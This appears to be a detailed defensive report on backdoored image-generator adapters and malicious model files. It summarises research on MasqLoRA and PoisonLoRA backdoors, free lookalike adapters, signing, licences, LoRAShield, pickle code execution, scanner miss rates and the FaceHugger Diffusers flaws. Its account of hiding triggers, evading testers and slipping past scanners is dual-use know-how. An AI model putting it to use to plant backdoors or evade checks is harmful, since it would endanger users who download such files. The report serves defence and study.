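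The scale at which somebody loads the adapter can determine whether the backdoor appears. With one of the adapters altered to print the web address, the success rate was 0% at a scale of 0.7, 4% at 0.8, 62% at 0.9 and 100% at 1.0. A user or tester who only loaded adapters at 0.7 would never have seen the backdoor. A low scale isn't dependable protection, though, because a publisher can multiply all the weights in the file before uploading it. Chen and colleagues point out that doubling the weights gives the same result as doubling the scale.

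Raising the scale above 1.0 made the web address appear without its trigger, in 26% of images from the same adapter at 1.1 and 40% at 1.3. With another adapter, the rate without the trigger reached 66% at 1.5. Raising the scale would therefore expose this backdoor to a tester who didn't know the trigger. It would not have exposed the backdoor for bloody images, which appeared without the trigger in 6% of images or fewer at scales up to 1.5. With one adapter, the success rate with the trigger also fell, from 100% at 1.2 to 6% at 1.5.

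An adapter's rank also affects how often a backdoor works. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the web address almost never appeared with a rank-4 adapter but appeared in over 95% of images at rank 32. A low rank does not make a file safe, however, since MasqLoRA reached its near-perfect rate with rank 8 in the text encoder and rank 16 in the denoiser.

### Transfer to other base models

People often load an adapter on a different checkpoint from the one its publisher used, and they choose their own scale. Chen and colleagues designed PoisonLoRA to survive both changes. Suppose the base weights change from $W$ to $W + D$ and the scale from $s$ to $s + e$. The combined weights are then

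$$(W + D) + (s + e)BA = W + s\left(BA + \frac{D + e\,BA}{s}\right)$$

The original base model and scale would give the same result if the adapter's weights were changed by the fraction on the right. Training therefore aims for a backdoor that still works when the weights are slightly off. At each step, the program first shifts the adapter's weights slightly in the direction that most weakens the attack, then computes the update from the shifted weights.

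The argument covers only modest changes. The difference $D$ between two checkpoints is usually not low-rank, so adjusting a low-rank adapter can only approximate it. The tests are better evidence than the derivation. Chen and colleagues took adapters they had altered on DreamShaper and ran them on three other popular checkpoints with Civitai's online generator. The logo appeared in 94% to 99% of images and the web address in 94% to 100%. On four further checkpoints at LibLib, the logo appeared in 83% to 100% of images and the web address in 87% to 93%. Each setting had 100 images.

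These results show transfer only between closely related models. The adapters fit Stable Diffusion 1.5 and checkpoints derived from it, but they can't be loaded on SDXL or FLUX, whose matrices have different sizes. The hubs' rules also forbid explicit images, so Chen and colleagues ran only the logo and web-address attacks there. The transfer figures therefore don't cover the secret-string attack, which hubs have most reason to worry about.

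The online tests also weaken the claim that the backdoors rarely activate by accident. On LibLib, the logo appeared without its trigger in 18% of images from DreamShaper and 5% to 11% from the other four checkpoints. When Chen and colleagues varied the sampler, the rule that decides how much noise to remove at each step, the accidental rate for the logo ranged from 8% to 27% across the two hubs. The rate for the web address stayed at 0% throughout. A user might attribute an occasional Nike logo to chance, particularly since clean models sometimes draw it too, but would be far more likely to notice if 27% of images were unexpectedly bloody.

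Users are unlikely to recognize an altered adapter from its style alone. In an anonymous survey with more than 1,200 responses, people rated the similarity in style between two pictures on a scale from 0 to 10. Pairs with one picture from a clean adapter and one from its altered copy averaged between 7.2 and 9.0, depending on the adapter. Pairs from the same clean adapter averaged 8.1. When asked to pick the better picture, evaluators chose the one from the altered adapter in 40% to 60% of comparisons. These ratings cover only the logo and web-address attacks.

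### What other teams found

Liu and Zhang rebuilt both attacks, MasqLoRA and PoisonLoRA, to test a detector. Each attack has two versions, and they made 120 adapters for each version, 480 in all, with varied subjects, triggers and targets. They write that the adapters performed well on both clean and triggered prompts, but they give no success rates. This is still useful confirmation that people outside the original teams could get both attacks to work.

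They also found that most fragments of a trigger, and most words with vectors close to the trigger's, could set off the backdoor. In their account, each poisoned picture used in training adds a component aligned with the trigger's average vector $\bar{h}$ to the weight change, so the response to any other word with vector $h$ is roughly proportional to the overlap $\bar{h}^\top h$. For example, if the trigger is "fashion", "fashionable" gets much of the same response.

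Because words close to the trigger can also activate the backdoor, accidental activation should be more common in real use than in Chen and colleagues' test. They used everyday photo captions that lacked the trigger, and most such captions contain nothing close to it. Someone who often writes prompts about athletic clothing may activate a "sportswear" backdoor more often than the table suggests. This also makes testing easier, since a prompt close to the trigger may be enough to reveal the target.

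*LoRango* also includes MasqLoRA in its comparison. The attack still worked on SDXL, succeeding in 90.3% of 3,000 images, nine points below the original result. Both evaluations used the same judge, so the gap probably comes from the training or the prompts.

Success rates were much lower on newer designs. In a test with 20 images per model, *LoRango* reports success in 18 images on SDXL, four on Stable Diffusion 3 and five on FLUX.1-schnell. With so few images, four successes are compatible with a true rate of about 6% to 44%, and five with about 9% to 49%. Both ranges are far below MasqLoRA's rate on SDXL, so the drop is real, but its size is uncertain.

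One likely reason is that these two generators get much of their information about the prompt from an additional, larger text encoder. MasqLoRA changes a phrase's vector in the kind of text encoder that Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL use, so much of the original meaning would remain in the larger encoder if the attack didn't alter it. The result also depends on how carefully a competing team adapted the attack. It doesn't mean FLUX adapters are safe, since *LoRango*'s own attack, which needs two files, reached 95% on Stable Diffusion 3 and 80% on FLUX in the same test.

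PoisonLoRA's secret-string attack may carry over better because it edits the weights that receive the text and leaves the text encoder unchanged. Liu and Zhang applied it to two newer generators, Hunyuan-DiT and SANA, using two secret strings. They report their detector's performance but not how often the backdoor worked.

### Judges, prompts and old base models

Lyu and colleagues measured the 99.8% on 15,000 images, all generated from one sentence, "a photo of a cool car", and differing only in their random starting noise. The figure is therefore very precise for that sentence but a poor guide to longer prompts. EvilEdit, for example, scored much lower with everyday photo captions. MasqLoRA might do better with them, since it changes the phrase's meaning before the denoiser receives it, but the paper doesn't test this. Chen and colleagues generated 500 images per setting from 50 captions,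 ten images each, which is a fairer sample of ordinary prompts but still a small one.

"Horror" and "deformity" are harder to judge than the presence of a cat, because they are matters of degree and image generators produce deformed hands and faces without any backdoor. Lyu and colleagues again relied on Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge the six disturbing categories, and they report no rates for clean style adapters for comparison. If the judge also counted 10% of a clean cyberpunk adapter's images as deformed, the backdoor would account for less of the 88.1% reported for cyberpunk and deformity. This is less of a concern for the nudity figures, 79.1% to 87.5%, though an automatic judge can also miss explicit images. Chen and colleagues' success rates are probably more accurate, because people rechecked their judge's rejections.

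Almost every success rate for these two attacks was measured on Stable Diffusion 1.5, released in 2022, or SDXL, released in 2023. Those models were a sensible choice while people were still publishing adapters for them. Chen and colleagues counted 261 new Stable Diffusion 1.5 adapters on LibLib in a single month in mid-2025. Many users have since moved to FLUX.2 and other recent generators, but neither paper reports results for those.

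## Choosing a file: publisher, history and licence

A backdoor in an adapter has no effect until someone loads the file, so the easiest protection is not to download a doubtful file. Users make that decision before inspecting the weights, based on the file's page on the hub. The publisher wrote most of that page, so the harder an item is to fake, the stronger it is as evidence.

### What a download page can establish

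A long record of uploads under one account is useful because users of the earlier files have had time to report problems. It is less useful against a backdoor triggered by a secret string, which ordinary users are unlikely to enter. People also sell and steal accounts, so the current uploader may not be the person who built the record.

Download counts are weaker evidence still. In May 2026, someone copied OpenAI's description of its Privacy Filter, a model that finds personal data in text, onto another Hugging Face page. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the copy topped the hub's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes within 18 hours. HiddenLayer, the security company that found the fake, thought the downloads were probably inflated (*Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"*, 2026). The file contained malicious code, not an image backdoor,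 but people choose adapters by the same numbers. Checking the account name would have helped, since the real model belonged to "openai" and the copy to "Open-OSS".

Many uploads are copies not meant to deceive anyone, like the thousands of models that Civitai users moved to Hugging Face after a ban. If the original page still exists, a user can compare the two files' hashes. If they match, the user has to judge only the original publisher. A mismatch proves little, because correcting one word of a file's metadata changes its hash. The comparison should use the full SHA-256 hash, which has 64 hexadecimal digits. A shortened hash of ten digits has about a trillion possible values, which is enough to detect a damaged download but not to stop a determined forger.

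Users can only partly check an adapter's stated base model. The adapter's matrix sizes show which family it belongs to, such as Stable Diffusion 1.5 or SDXL, but not which checkpoint in that family its maker used. Some training programs write the base model's name and a count of caption words into the safetensors metadata. A careless attacker might leave the trigger among those words, but anyone can edit or delete the metadata. PoisonLoRA's secret-string attack uses no training pictures, so even a complete and truthful account of the training data would not reveal it.

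A list of parent models allows a stronger check, provided the parents are still available. Suppose a publisher describes checkpoint $M$ as a weighted average of $P_1$ and $P_2$. For each matrix, an inspector can calculate the proportions $a$ and $b$ that make the remainder

$$R = M - aP_1 - bP_2$$

as small as possible. A 768-by-768 matrix gives 589,824 numbers to explain with only two unknowns, so an honest merge leaves almost nothing except rounding errors. If the publisher also merged in an undeclared rank-8 adapter, $R$ would be close to a matrix of rank 8. This arithmetic doesn't work for merging methods more complicated than averaging, or for a merge that its publisher trained further. It also can't find a backdoor that was already in one of the parents.

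### Free lookalikes of paid adapters

Chen and colleagues describe how an attacker could persuade people to choose a backdoored adapter. The attacker picks a popular adapter from a hub's leaderboard, often one that costs money, and publishes an altered version for free. People looking for that style then find a free file that produces it, and the preview pictures can be genuine.

On one adapter, training a copy with a hidden logo or web address took only 17 to 25 minutes. The attacker needs the original file, so they may have to buy it once. Hubs that compare hashes to catch reposts won't detect the altered copy.

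In a pilot by Chen and colleagues, benign-looking variants of popular adapters gained more than 100 downloads within 24 hours. That is a lot for an unknown upload, since most models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 downloads in total. The pilot is evidence that strangers will download a lookalike. But the researchers kept their poisoned adapters private, so the pilot does not show how far one would spread before somebody reported it.

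It makes sense to check whether the original publisher links to the free version. If not, the original's reviews and reputation don't apply to it. The file may still be an imitation made in good faith, but the user is trusting an unknown uploader based only on attractive pictures.

### What a signature proves

A cryptographic signature can show whether a file comes from the publisher named on the page. The publisher's software lists the model's files with a hash of each and signs the list with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if a single bit of the files has changed. The Open Source Security Foundation's standard, OpenSSF Model Signing, uses one signature for the whole list (OpenSSF, 2025).

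Someone also has to connect the key to a person or company. Sigstore, a signing service, issues a certificate that is tied to the signer's existing login and lasts just long enough to sign one model. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, a transparency log records the signatures, which lets a company notice if a rogue employee releases a model in its name. The OpenSSF standard also accepts self-signed certificates and bare keys. With those, a valid signature may show only that someone holding an unidentified key signed the file.

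A signature is not evidence of how a model behaves. Google (2025) presents signing as a guarantee that users can trust a model, assuming nobody has compromised the training infrastructure. That assumption is reasonable for a company protecting its own releases, but the publisher of a community adapter may be the attacker, whose signature on a backdoored file would be valid. Signing would still make it harder to pass off a lookalike as the original, and harder for publishers to deny having released a file.

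Publishers on Hugging Face can sign each commit (an upload or change) and register their public key with their account to get a "Verified" badge. Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG* points out that, without a signature, anyone can submit a change to their own repository under Elon Musk's name and email address. An "Unverified" badge means the commit is signed but Hugging Face could not verify the signature.

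Few Hugging Face publishers signed their commits in 2023, the latest year covered by *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024). Of 2.02 million commits, about 1,240 had signatures, and only 296 of those were valid. Hugging Face did not publish the signers' keys, so the researchers couldn't find out why the others failed. On Maven Central, which hosts Java software and requires signing, 97.1% of files had signatures, so relying on publishers to sign voluntarily evidently doesn't work.

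Hubs could make signing automatic instead. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a trial on Kaggle, Google's hub for data and models, in which the upload software signed each model under the uploader's account. NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. IBM signs its Granite models, but its *Granite trust, safety and security* page still calls the feature experimental. Unlike these large companies, hobbyists don't normally sign their adapters, so a missing signature on one is no reason for suspicion.

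### Gaps in the lineage record

Hugging Face has metadata fields for a model's licence, base model and training datasets. *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (2026) started with 3,988 language models and followed these fields from model to parent until it found nothing new. This method can trace a model's ancestry only as far back as publishers have filled in the fields.

Publishers often don't name the dataset a model was trained on. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, collected the metadata of 1.92 million Hugging Face models in August 2025. They kept the models with at least one like and added the ancestors those models listed, for a total of 152,246. They could link only 39,942 of these, about 26%, to a training dataset. A blank base-model field is harder to interpret, because the model may have no parent or its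 publisher may not have mentioned one. If a popular checkpoint turns out to have a backdoor, a warning about it may never reach the users of a derivative that doesn't list it as a base model.

Licences are often missing too. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) reports that 188,976 language models had no licence information, compared with 128,157 that did. The researchers trained a classifier to guess the missing licences, then looked for conflicts between parent and child models. They could compare 64,669 pairs using declared licences alone and 141,669 with the guesses added. Such guesses may be good enough to estimate how common conflicts are, but they don't give anyone permission to use a model. The researchers also kept only one primary parent for each merge, so their count would miss conflicts with any other parent.

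Even when a model declares a licence, its files may not include the licence text or a copyright notice. Jewitt and colleagues examined 4,077 models labelled with MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD licences, which permit almost any use if people keep the licence text and notices. Only 4.2% included the full text, and 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice. Where a training dataset had both, 27.59% of the models trained on it kept the dataset's notice. Every model had downstream applications, and most had at least one like, so the typical upload is probably no better documented.

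These counts come from Hugging Face and cover either all kinds of models or only language models. They are a poor basis for estimating the gaps on Civitai, where publishers choose permissions from a form.

### The licences

Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL have OpenRAIL-type licences. These belong to the Responsible AI Licences, which Jewitt and colleagues describe as open-source terms with added restrictions on behaviour. The Stable Diffusion versions allow people to use, change and sell the model, but not for listed purposes, which include breaking the law, exploiting children and harassing people. Anyone who distributes a derivative must impose the same restrictions on its users, so the restrictions should apply to every later adapter and merge. The list doesn't forbid sexual images as such, and it has no clause about hidden behaviour.

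Stability AI changed its licensing for the Stable Diffusion 3 family. Under its Community License of July 2024, people and organisations with annual revenue under $1 million can use the models commercially for free, and larger ones need a paid licence. Users must also follow the company's acceptable-use policy, which it revised in July 2025 to prohibit sexually explicit content.

Black Forest Labs, which makes FLUX, uses different licences for different models. FLUX.1-schnell and the 4-billion-weight version of FLUX.2 Klein have the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. FLUX.1-dev and the 9-billion-weight Klein have non-commercial licences, which also restrict adapters and merges derived from them, although people may generally sell the pictures they make. A business therefore can't tell whether it may use an adapter from the label "FLUX" alone. Companies also revise their terms, so the relevant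 licence text is the one for the exact base model and version.

Civitai also lets publishers set permissions for each model. They choose whether others must give credit and whether others may share merges, sell the model or its merges, sell generated images, or run the file on a paid generation service. They also choose whether a merge may have different permissions from the original. These choices can't loosen the base model's licence. For example, a publisher who allows sales of a FLUX.1-dev adapter is offering a right that Black Forest Labs may not have given them.

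A backdoored adapter can have impeccable licence terms, so licences are mainly useful after the fact. A hub can remove an unauthorised lookalike for violating the original's terms without having to prove that it contains a backdoor, which could be much quicker. A company can hold a named supplier to a contract. But an anonymous uploader who intends to deceive people has little reason to respect a licence, and the victim may have nobody to sue.

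### A merge whose parents conflict

Suppose Mara wants to publish a merge of three SDXL files on Civitai. The files and their names are invented, but the permissions are of the kinds that publishers can choose:

| File | May others share merges? | May they sell merges? | Must they give credit? | Permissions on a merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour, a checkpoint | Yes | Yes | No | Must match Harbour's |
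| Ink, an adapter | Yes | No | Yes | May differ if the ban on sales and the credit remain |
| Lantern, an adapter | No | No | Yes | Not applicable |

Lantern is the easiest to deal with. Mara can't share a merge that contains it, but she can suggest that users download Lantern themselves and stack it with her file.

Harbour and Ink each allow merges, but Mara can't publish a merge of the two because Harbour's terms require her to let others sell the result and Ink's terms forbid selling it. Crediting both publishers doesn't resolve the conflict, and she can't just apply the stricter rule because Harbour's permissions must stay the same. She could ask one of the publishers for an exception, leave Ink out, or recommend stacking for that adapter too. SDXL's use restrictions apply whatever she chooses.

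If Mara leaves the adapter Ink off the list of parents, nothing on her page will look wrong. An inspector who has Harbour can subtract its weights from those of the merge and find the low-rank difference left by the undeclared adapter. That would show that the list is incomplete, but the inspector would still have to test whether Ink contained a backdoor.

### LoRAShield: editing an adapter before release

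A licence can forbid people to make sexual or violent pictures with an honest publisher's adapter. Chen, Li and colleagues (*LoRAShield*, 2025) propose altering the adapter so that it resists such requests. The publisher names an unwanted concept when uploading, and the hub edits the file before anyone can download it. The hub doesn't need the training pictures, which the publisher may want to keep private.

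The edit affects the cross-attention matrices. If $\Delta = BA$ is the adapter's original change to one of these matrices, the program looks for a new change $\hat{\Delta}$ that minimises

$$\lVert (W+s\hat{\Delta})h_t - (W+s\Delta)h_0 \rVert^2 + \eta \lVert \hat{\Delta} - \Delta \rVert^2$$

$h_t$ is the vector for the forbidden word, and $h_0$ is the vector for a harmless replacement. The first term makes the edited adapter respond to a forbidden word such as "nude" as the original responded to the replacement. The second term keeps the edited weights close to the original ones, and $\eta$ sets the balance between the two terms.

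Blocking one word would be easy to evade, so a language model supplies five synonyms and five opposites. If a concept has no opposite, the program uses an empty prompt as the replacement. To keep the block from depending on one exact wording, the program also disturbs the weights before each update, a technique PoisonLoRA's training also uses. Finally, it compresses the edited change back to the adapter's original rank.

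Many of the same researchers later worked on PoisonLoRA, whose secret-string attack is nearly the same calculation in reverse. LoRAShield makes an adapter respond harmlessly to a forbidden word, while the attack makes it produce forbidden content when given a meaningless string. Both take about 15 seconds and 0.23 gigabytes of memory. Editing all 868,069 adapters that Civitai users reportedly trained in one month, at 14 seconds each, would keep about five processors busy for that month, so the computing required shouldn't deter a large hub.

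The researchers made 500 images for each setting and used the detector NudeNet to measure nudity. The rates below are for two style adapters before and after editing:

| Base model | 3D style, before → after | Pixel art, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 67% → 9% | 28% → 6% |
| DreamShaper | 63% → 2% | 55% → 9% |
| Realistic Vision | 74% → 13% | 59% → 9% |

People who checked the flagged images found many false alarms, so the remaining rates may be too high, unless the explicit images that NudeNet missed offset them. The evidence for blocking gore is more limited. For two adapters, one of a cat and one of Donald Trump, the researchers report how closely the images matched the idea of blood, but not how many images were bloody. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the cat adapter's blood score fell from 14.1 to 12.6, while the 3D adapter's nudity score fell from 19.7 to 15.2.

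The edited adapters mostly kept their ordinary function. In nine of the 12 combinations of adapter and base model, editing changed the overall set of images less than changing the random starting noise did. The three exceptions all involved the cat adapter, and the differences there were small.

Someone who downloads the edited file can still try to defeat the block. When the researchers tested four published methods for writing evasive prompts, nudity stayed much lower than with the original adapter. They also combined the edited 3D adapter with five popular ones on DreamShaper. A clothing adapter raised the edited adapter's nudity rate from 2% to 8%, while the unedited version reached 70%. The other combinations are a weak test, because even the unedited adapter produced nudity in only 6% to 22% of images. No result covers retraining the edited file on a few explicit pictures, an obvious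 thing for a determined person to try.

Lowering the scale also weakens the block in principle. If the edit works perfectly at a scale of 1, the response to the forbidden word at a lower scale $s$ is

$$(1-s)\,Wh_t + s\,(W+\Delta)h_0$$

At a scale of 0.4, 60% of the base model's own response to the word remains, but measured nudity stayed low at scales of 0.4 and above. A lower scale would also weaken the adapter's style or likeness, so the person misusing it would lose some of what they wanted.

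A licence clause against misuse is free to add and can cover uses that no edit to the adapter could prevent, such as posting an innocent-looking picture to harass someone. Enforcing it depends on finding the person responsible, usually after the harm is done. LoRAShield's edit to an adapter works even against anonymous users, but only for concepts the publisher named in advance and only while that adapter is loaded. An honest publisher has good reason to use both, since the clause still applies to someone who undoes the edit.

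LoRAShield would probably not remove a backdoor from a dishonest publisher's adapter. An edit that changes the response to the word "nude" and leaves the rest of the adapter almost unchanged could easily miss a secret trigger, which need not resemble that word.

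## Opening a file: malicious code and the scanners that look for it

Choosing a publisher carefully makes a bad download less likely, but the user still has to open the file. Any malicious code in a pickle file runs when the file is opened, even if nobody generates an image.

### How opening a pickle file runs code

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving almost any object from a running program. As Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains, a pickle file is a series of instructions, and the loader carries them out in order. To rebuild one matrix of an adapter, the loader works roughly like this:

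1. It reads the name of a function, such as PyTorch's function for rebuilding an array, and imports that function.
2. It reads the function's inputs, which here are the matrix's shape and the location of its numbers.
3. At an instruction called REDUCE, it calls the function with those inputs and keeps the result.
4. At an instruction called STOP, it returns the finished object to the program that asked for it.

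The file's creator chooses the function in step 1, and Python's ordinary loader imports whatever is named there. An attacker can name a function that runs system commands and supply a command as its input. The command runs at step 3, before the program has received any weights to inspect.

The remaining instructions can still rebuild a working adapter. In Hugging Face's demonstration, the planted code prints a message and then the expected data loads. The fact that an adapter works therefore doesn't show that opening it was harmless.

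Checkpoints and adapters in pickle format usually have names ending in .ckpt, .pt, .pth or .bin. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found pickle files in 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads in March 2025. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found them in only 9.3% of similarly popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. New uploads do seem to use pickle much less, but most of the gap may come from leaving out older repositories, so it doesn't show that pickle has nearly disappeared. Both counts cover all kinds of models, not just image generators.

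### Why safetensors is different

A safetensors file contains no instructions. It starts with a header in JSON, a plain-text format for names and values, and the rest is raw numbers. For a 768-by-8 matrix in a rank-8 adapter, the header gives the matrix's name, number type, shape, and start and end positions. The loader then copies the matrix's 12,288 bytes, two per number, into memory. The header has no field that tells the loader to call a function. According to PyTorch's *Safetensors*, the header can't exceed 100 megabytes, which prevents a malformed file from using up the computer's memory.

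Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI paid for an outside audit of the safetensors software before making it a default. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that the auditors found no critical flaw that would let a file run code. Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023) lists smaller problems, including crashes on malformed JSON and a loose specification that could lead two programs to read the same file differently.

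The audit also found that the tool for converting PyTorch files to safetensors could run malicious code. Conversion opens the pickle file, so converting a suspect checkpoint carries the same risk as loading it. Users should convert such files on an isolated machine or look for a safetensors copy from the original publisher.

A safe format doesn't protect against flaws in the program that loads the file, or against other files in the same download. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports several previously unknown flaws that allowed code to run in software with advertised security settings. In the paper's survey, users tended to trust such settings.

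A file can carry a malicious program without running it. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes language models in GGUF, a format that stores weights without pickle instructions. In the main campaign, the attacker appended to the weights a Windows program for controlling the victim's computer. A later change made the model print a command that would unpack the program, but a person or other software still had to run that command. Düzgün scanned 3.27 million repositories and found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads in total. Far fewer people may have run the command.

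### What the hubs scan

Hugging Face scans every file with ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program, each time someone uploads a change. ClamAV mainly looks for malware that its maintainers already know about, and Hugging Face says it doesn't cover pickle exploits. Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* describes two badges, "ok" and "infected". A file with neither badge isn't necessarily clean, because it may still be waiting for its scan or the scan may have failed.

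A second scan uses a tool called PickleScan to check pickle files. It reads a file's instructions without carrying them out and lists every function the file would import. Hugging Face displays the list beside the file and highlights suspicious entries. Someone who knows Python can use the list to spot imports that an adapter has no good reason to make, such as a function for running system commands. Most people who download image models would have to rely on the label.

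Qin and colleagues collected the labels on 8,859 pickle files from popular repositories. Of these, 5,840 were labelled "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". PickleScan has lists of both safe and dangerous imports, so "caution" probably means that a file imports something on neither list. About a third of the files had this label, so users could easily learn to ignore it.

The researchers inspected all 21 "unsafe" files by hand and found nothing malicious. Most were image-recognition models that used a common Python function attackers can also use. This result doesn't show that the "unsafe" label is worthless, because malicious files seldom stay online long enough to become popular, so a sample of popular repositories would contain few of them.

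Two outside companies, JFrog and Protect AI, also scan files on Hugging Face, which shows their results alongside its own. JFrog's scanner examines any code it finds in a model file and looks for malicious use, instead of raising an alarm just because code is present, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on JFrog. Protect AI's scanner, Guardian, looks for known exploits in pickle and other formats and also draws on reports from paid bug hunters, according to the *Third-party scanner* page on Protect AI.

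If any scan finds an unsafe file, Hugging Face warns visitors and advises the repository's owner to delete it. That advice is of little use if the owner is the attacker. Hugging Face staff remove malicious repositories that people report, but a flagged file may remain available until they do.

Civitai also uses ClamAV, as its *ModelClamScan* reference page confirms, and checks pickle files separately. The page covers only the ClamAV scan and doesn't explain what a result means or what happens to a flagged file. Downloaders should therefore still treat a Civitai pickle file as untrusted even if they see no warning.

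The smaller hub Arc en Ciel has a stricter policy. It scans pickle uploads with ClamAV and tries to open them with a restricted loader, but it doesn't release them for normal download even if they pass. This protects users who ignore warnings, but it also makes older pickle-only models harder to get.

### Blocklists and allowlists

A blocklist scanner flags files that import functions known to be dangerous. ModelScan, made by Protect AI, works mainly this way. This approach can miss attacks because any of Python's many libraries might contain a function that an attacker can misuse. An allowlist scanner accepts only functions that someone has approved, so it should stop unfamiliar attacks, but it will also reject harmless models that use unapproved functions.

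Trail of Bits, the security company that audited safetensors, makes an allowlist scanner called Fickling. *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* describes how the company's staff built an allowlist for machine-learning files by examining 3,000 pickle files from top Hugging Face repositories and approving the harmless imports. An approved function must not be able to run code, read or change an object's attributes, import anything else or open another pickle. In the company's test, Fickling caught 100% of the malicious files and passed 99% of the clean ones.

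Qin and colleagues got almost the opposite result for clean files. They tested Fickling and other scanners on 959 harmless and 92 malicious pickle files, including their own scanner, DITTO:

| Scanner | Files it could scan | False alarms | Malicious files missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% |

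The choice of allowlist probably explains most of the disagreement. Qin and colleagues say that Fickling's default list permits only a few built-in Python functions, so it would reject nearly every PyTorch file. Trail of Bits tested the much longer machine-learning list. Its 99% figure may be somewhat optimistic, because the list and the clean test files both came from public Hugging Face repositories and the malicious files were made by inserting attacks into clean ones. Anyone relying on Fickling should check which list is active.

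The last two columns count only files that a scanner could read, which makes ModelScan look better than it is. Its 8.4% miss rate reflects seven misses among the 83 malicious files it could scan. It failed to scan another nine, so it caught 76 of the 92. All three older scanners failed on seven files that the researchers had packaged in less common ways. An unfinished scan should therefore count as a reason not to open the file.

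False alarms matter because malicious files are rare. If a hub received 10,000 pickle files, ten of them malicious, PickleScan at its measured rate would flag about 2,870 harmless files along with the ten. DITTO at its measured rate would flag about 70 harmless files, few enough for a small team to review.

DITTO does better because it checks what a file does with an import. It follows the pickle instructions without running the dangerous ones, then passes the relevant steps to a language model, which classifies them as part of normal loading or not. With its default model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DITTO missed none of the 92 malicious files, but with the smaller GPT-4.1-nano it missed 24. DITTO takes about four seconds per file, compared with a fifth of a second for the other scanners, but that is still fast enough for someone checking one download.

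Scanners can also fail because they read a file differently from the program that opens it. CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles* reports that the security company ReversingLabs found two malicious models that PickleScan had not flagged, probably for this reason. Hugging Face removed them soon after ReversingLabs reported them.

### Loaders that refuse unknown functions

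An allowlist can also work inside the loader. PyTorch's "weights-only" mode, the default since version 2.6, stops with an error if a pickle file tries to import a function outside a short list. This protects better than scanning the file beforehand, because the loader checks the same instructions it is about to carry out.

Kellas and colleagues tested weights-only mode on 84 malicious and 252 harmless files. The mode blocked every malicious file, whereas ModelScan missed nine, or 10.7%. Most of the malicious files in Qin and colleagues' test came from this collection, so the two ModelScan results aren't independent.

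Weights-only mode also refused 95 of the harmless files, or 37.7%. All 95 belonged to four libraries, two for recognising objects in pictures, one for analysing text and one for audio. That rate is a poor estimate for image generators, whose checkpoints and adapters consist mainly of ordinary arrays. In a broader sample of 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, 15.4% had at least one file that the mode would refuse.

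Kellas and colleagues developed a loader, PickleBall, to reduce such refusals. It analyses a library's source code to work out which functions its models need. PickleBall also blocked all the malicious files but refused only 20.2% of the harmless ones.

These refusals give developers a reason to switch the protection off. The text-analysis library flair did so in its loading code so that its models would open. Someone running an image program can't assume that a recent version of PyTorch protects them, because the program may also have switched the protection off.

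### An adapter that ran commands

In May 2026, the security researcher Hala Ali found a malicious Hugging Face repository called test-lora-weights. *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) lists two pickle files, lora_weights.bin and pytorch_lora_weights.bin. Either name would look normal to someone downloading an adapter.

Ali opened the files in a controlled environment. The files ran commands that identified the user and the computer, read system files and collected environment variables, which are settings that often include passwords or access keys. They also made encrypted connections to several outside addresses. Ali calls this possible data theft, which is fair because the report doesn't establish what the connections carried.

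The repository's name suggests a test, and it may have been someone's experiment, but that would not help a person whose access keys had left their computer. Hugging Face's scanners had already flagged the repository as unsafe, but it was still publicly available to download when Ali reported it on 5 May.

PyTorch's weights-only mode would probably have stopped these files, because its list of allowed functions doesn't include those that run system commands. Anyone who opened the files without that protection should replace every password and key that was accessible from the computer. Deleting the adapter isn't enough, because the commands have already run.

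The University of Oxford's *Use Open-Source AI models safely* recommends using safetensors where available, scanning a model before loading it, and testing it first in an isolated environment with no access to credentials or sensitive data. Following this advice would also have limited the damage. For a hobbyist, the isolated environment could be a rented machine with no saved logins.

### FaceHugger: code beside the weights

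Diffusers is Hugging Face's Python library for running image generators, with about 7 million downloads a month. Some repositories for it include a custom pipeline, which GCVE's *GHSA-J7W6-VPVQ-J3GM* (2026) describes as a Python file with its own loading class. Because the file is ordinary code, Diffusers is supposed to refuse to run it unless the user turns on the `trust_remote_code` setting.

*FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) showed that a malicious repository could run custom code without permission. Diffusers checked for custom code while downloading a repository but decided which code to load in a later step, so it could load code it had never checked. One of the flaws depended on changing the repository in the fraction of a second between the two steps, so it would have worked on only a small share of downloads.

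The flaws have three identifiers: CVE-2026-44827, CVE-2026-45804 and CVE-2026-44513. The last covers three variants that another researcher reported. Zaban and Shani reported their findings to Hugging Face on 19 March 2026, and Hugging Face fixed the flaws in Diffusers 0.38.0, released on 30 April. Their report describes how the attacks would work, not attacks on real users.

*GHSA-98h9-4798-4q5v* (OSV, 2026), the advisory for CVE-2026-44513, lists every version of Diffusers before 0.38.0 as vulnerable. The fix puts the permission check at the point where Diffusers loads custom code, whether from a hub or the user's disk. People who can't update immediately can reduce the risk by using only repositories they have audited and looking for unexpected Python files, but the advisory calls updating the only complete remedy. Image programs and server packages often include their own copy of Diffusers,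 so administrators have to check the version in each one.

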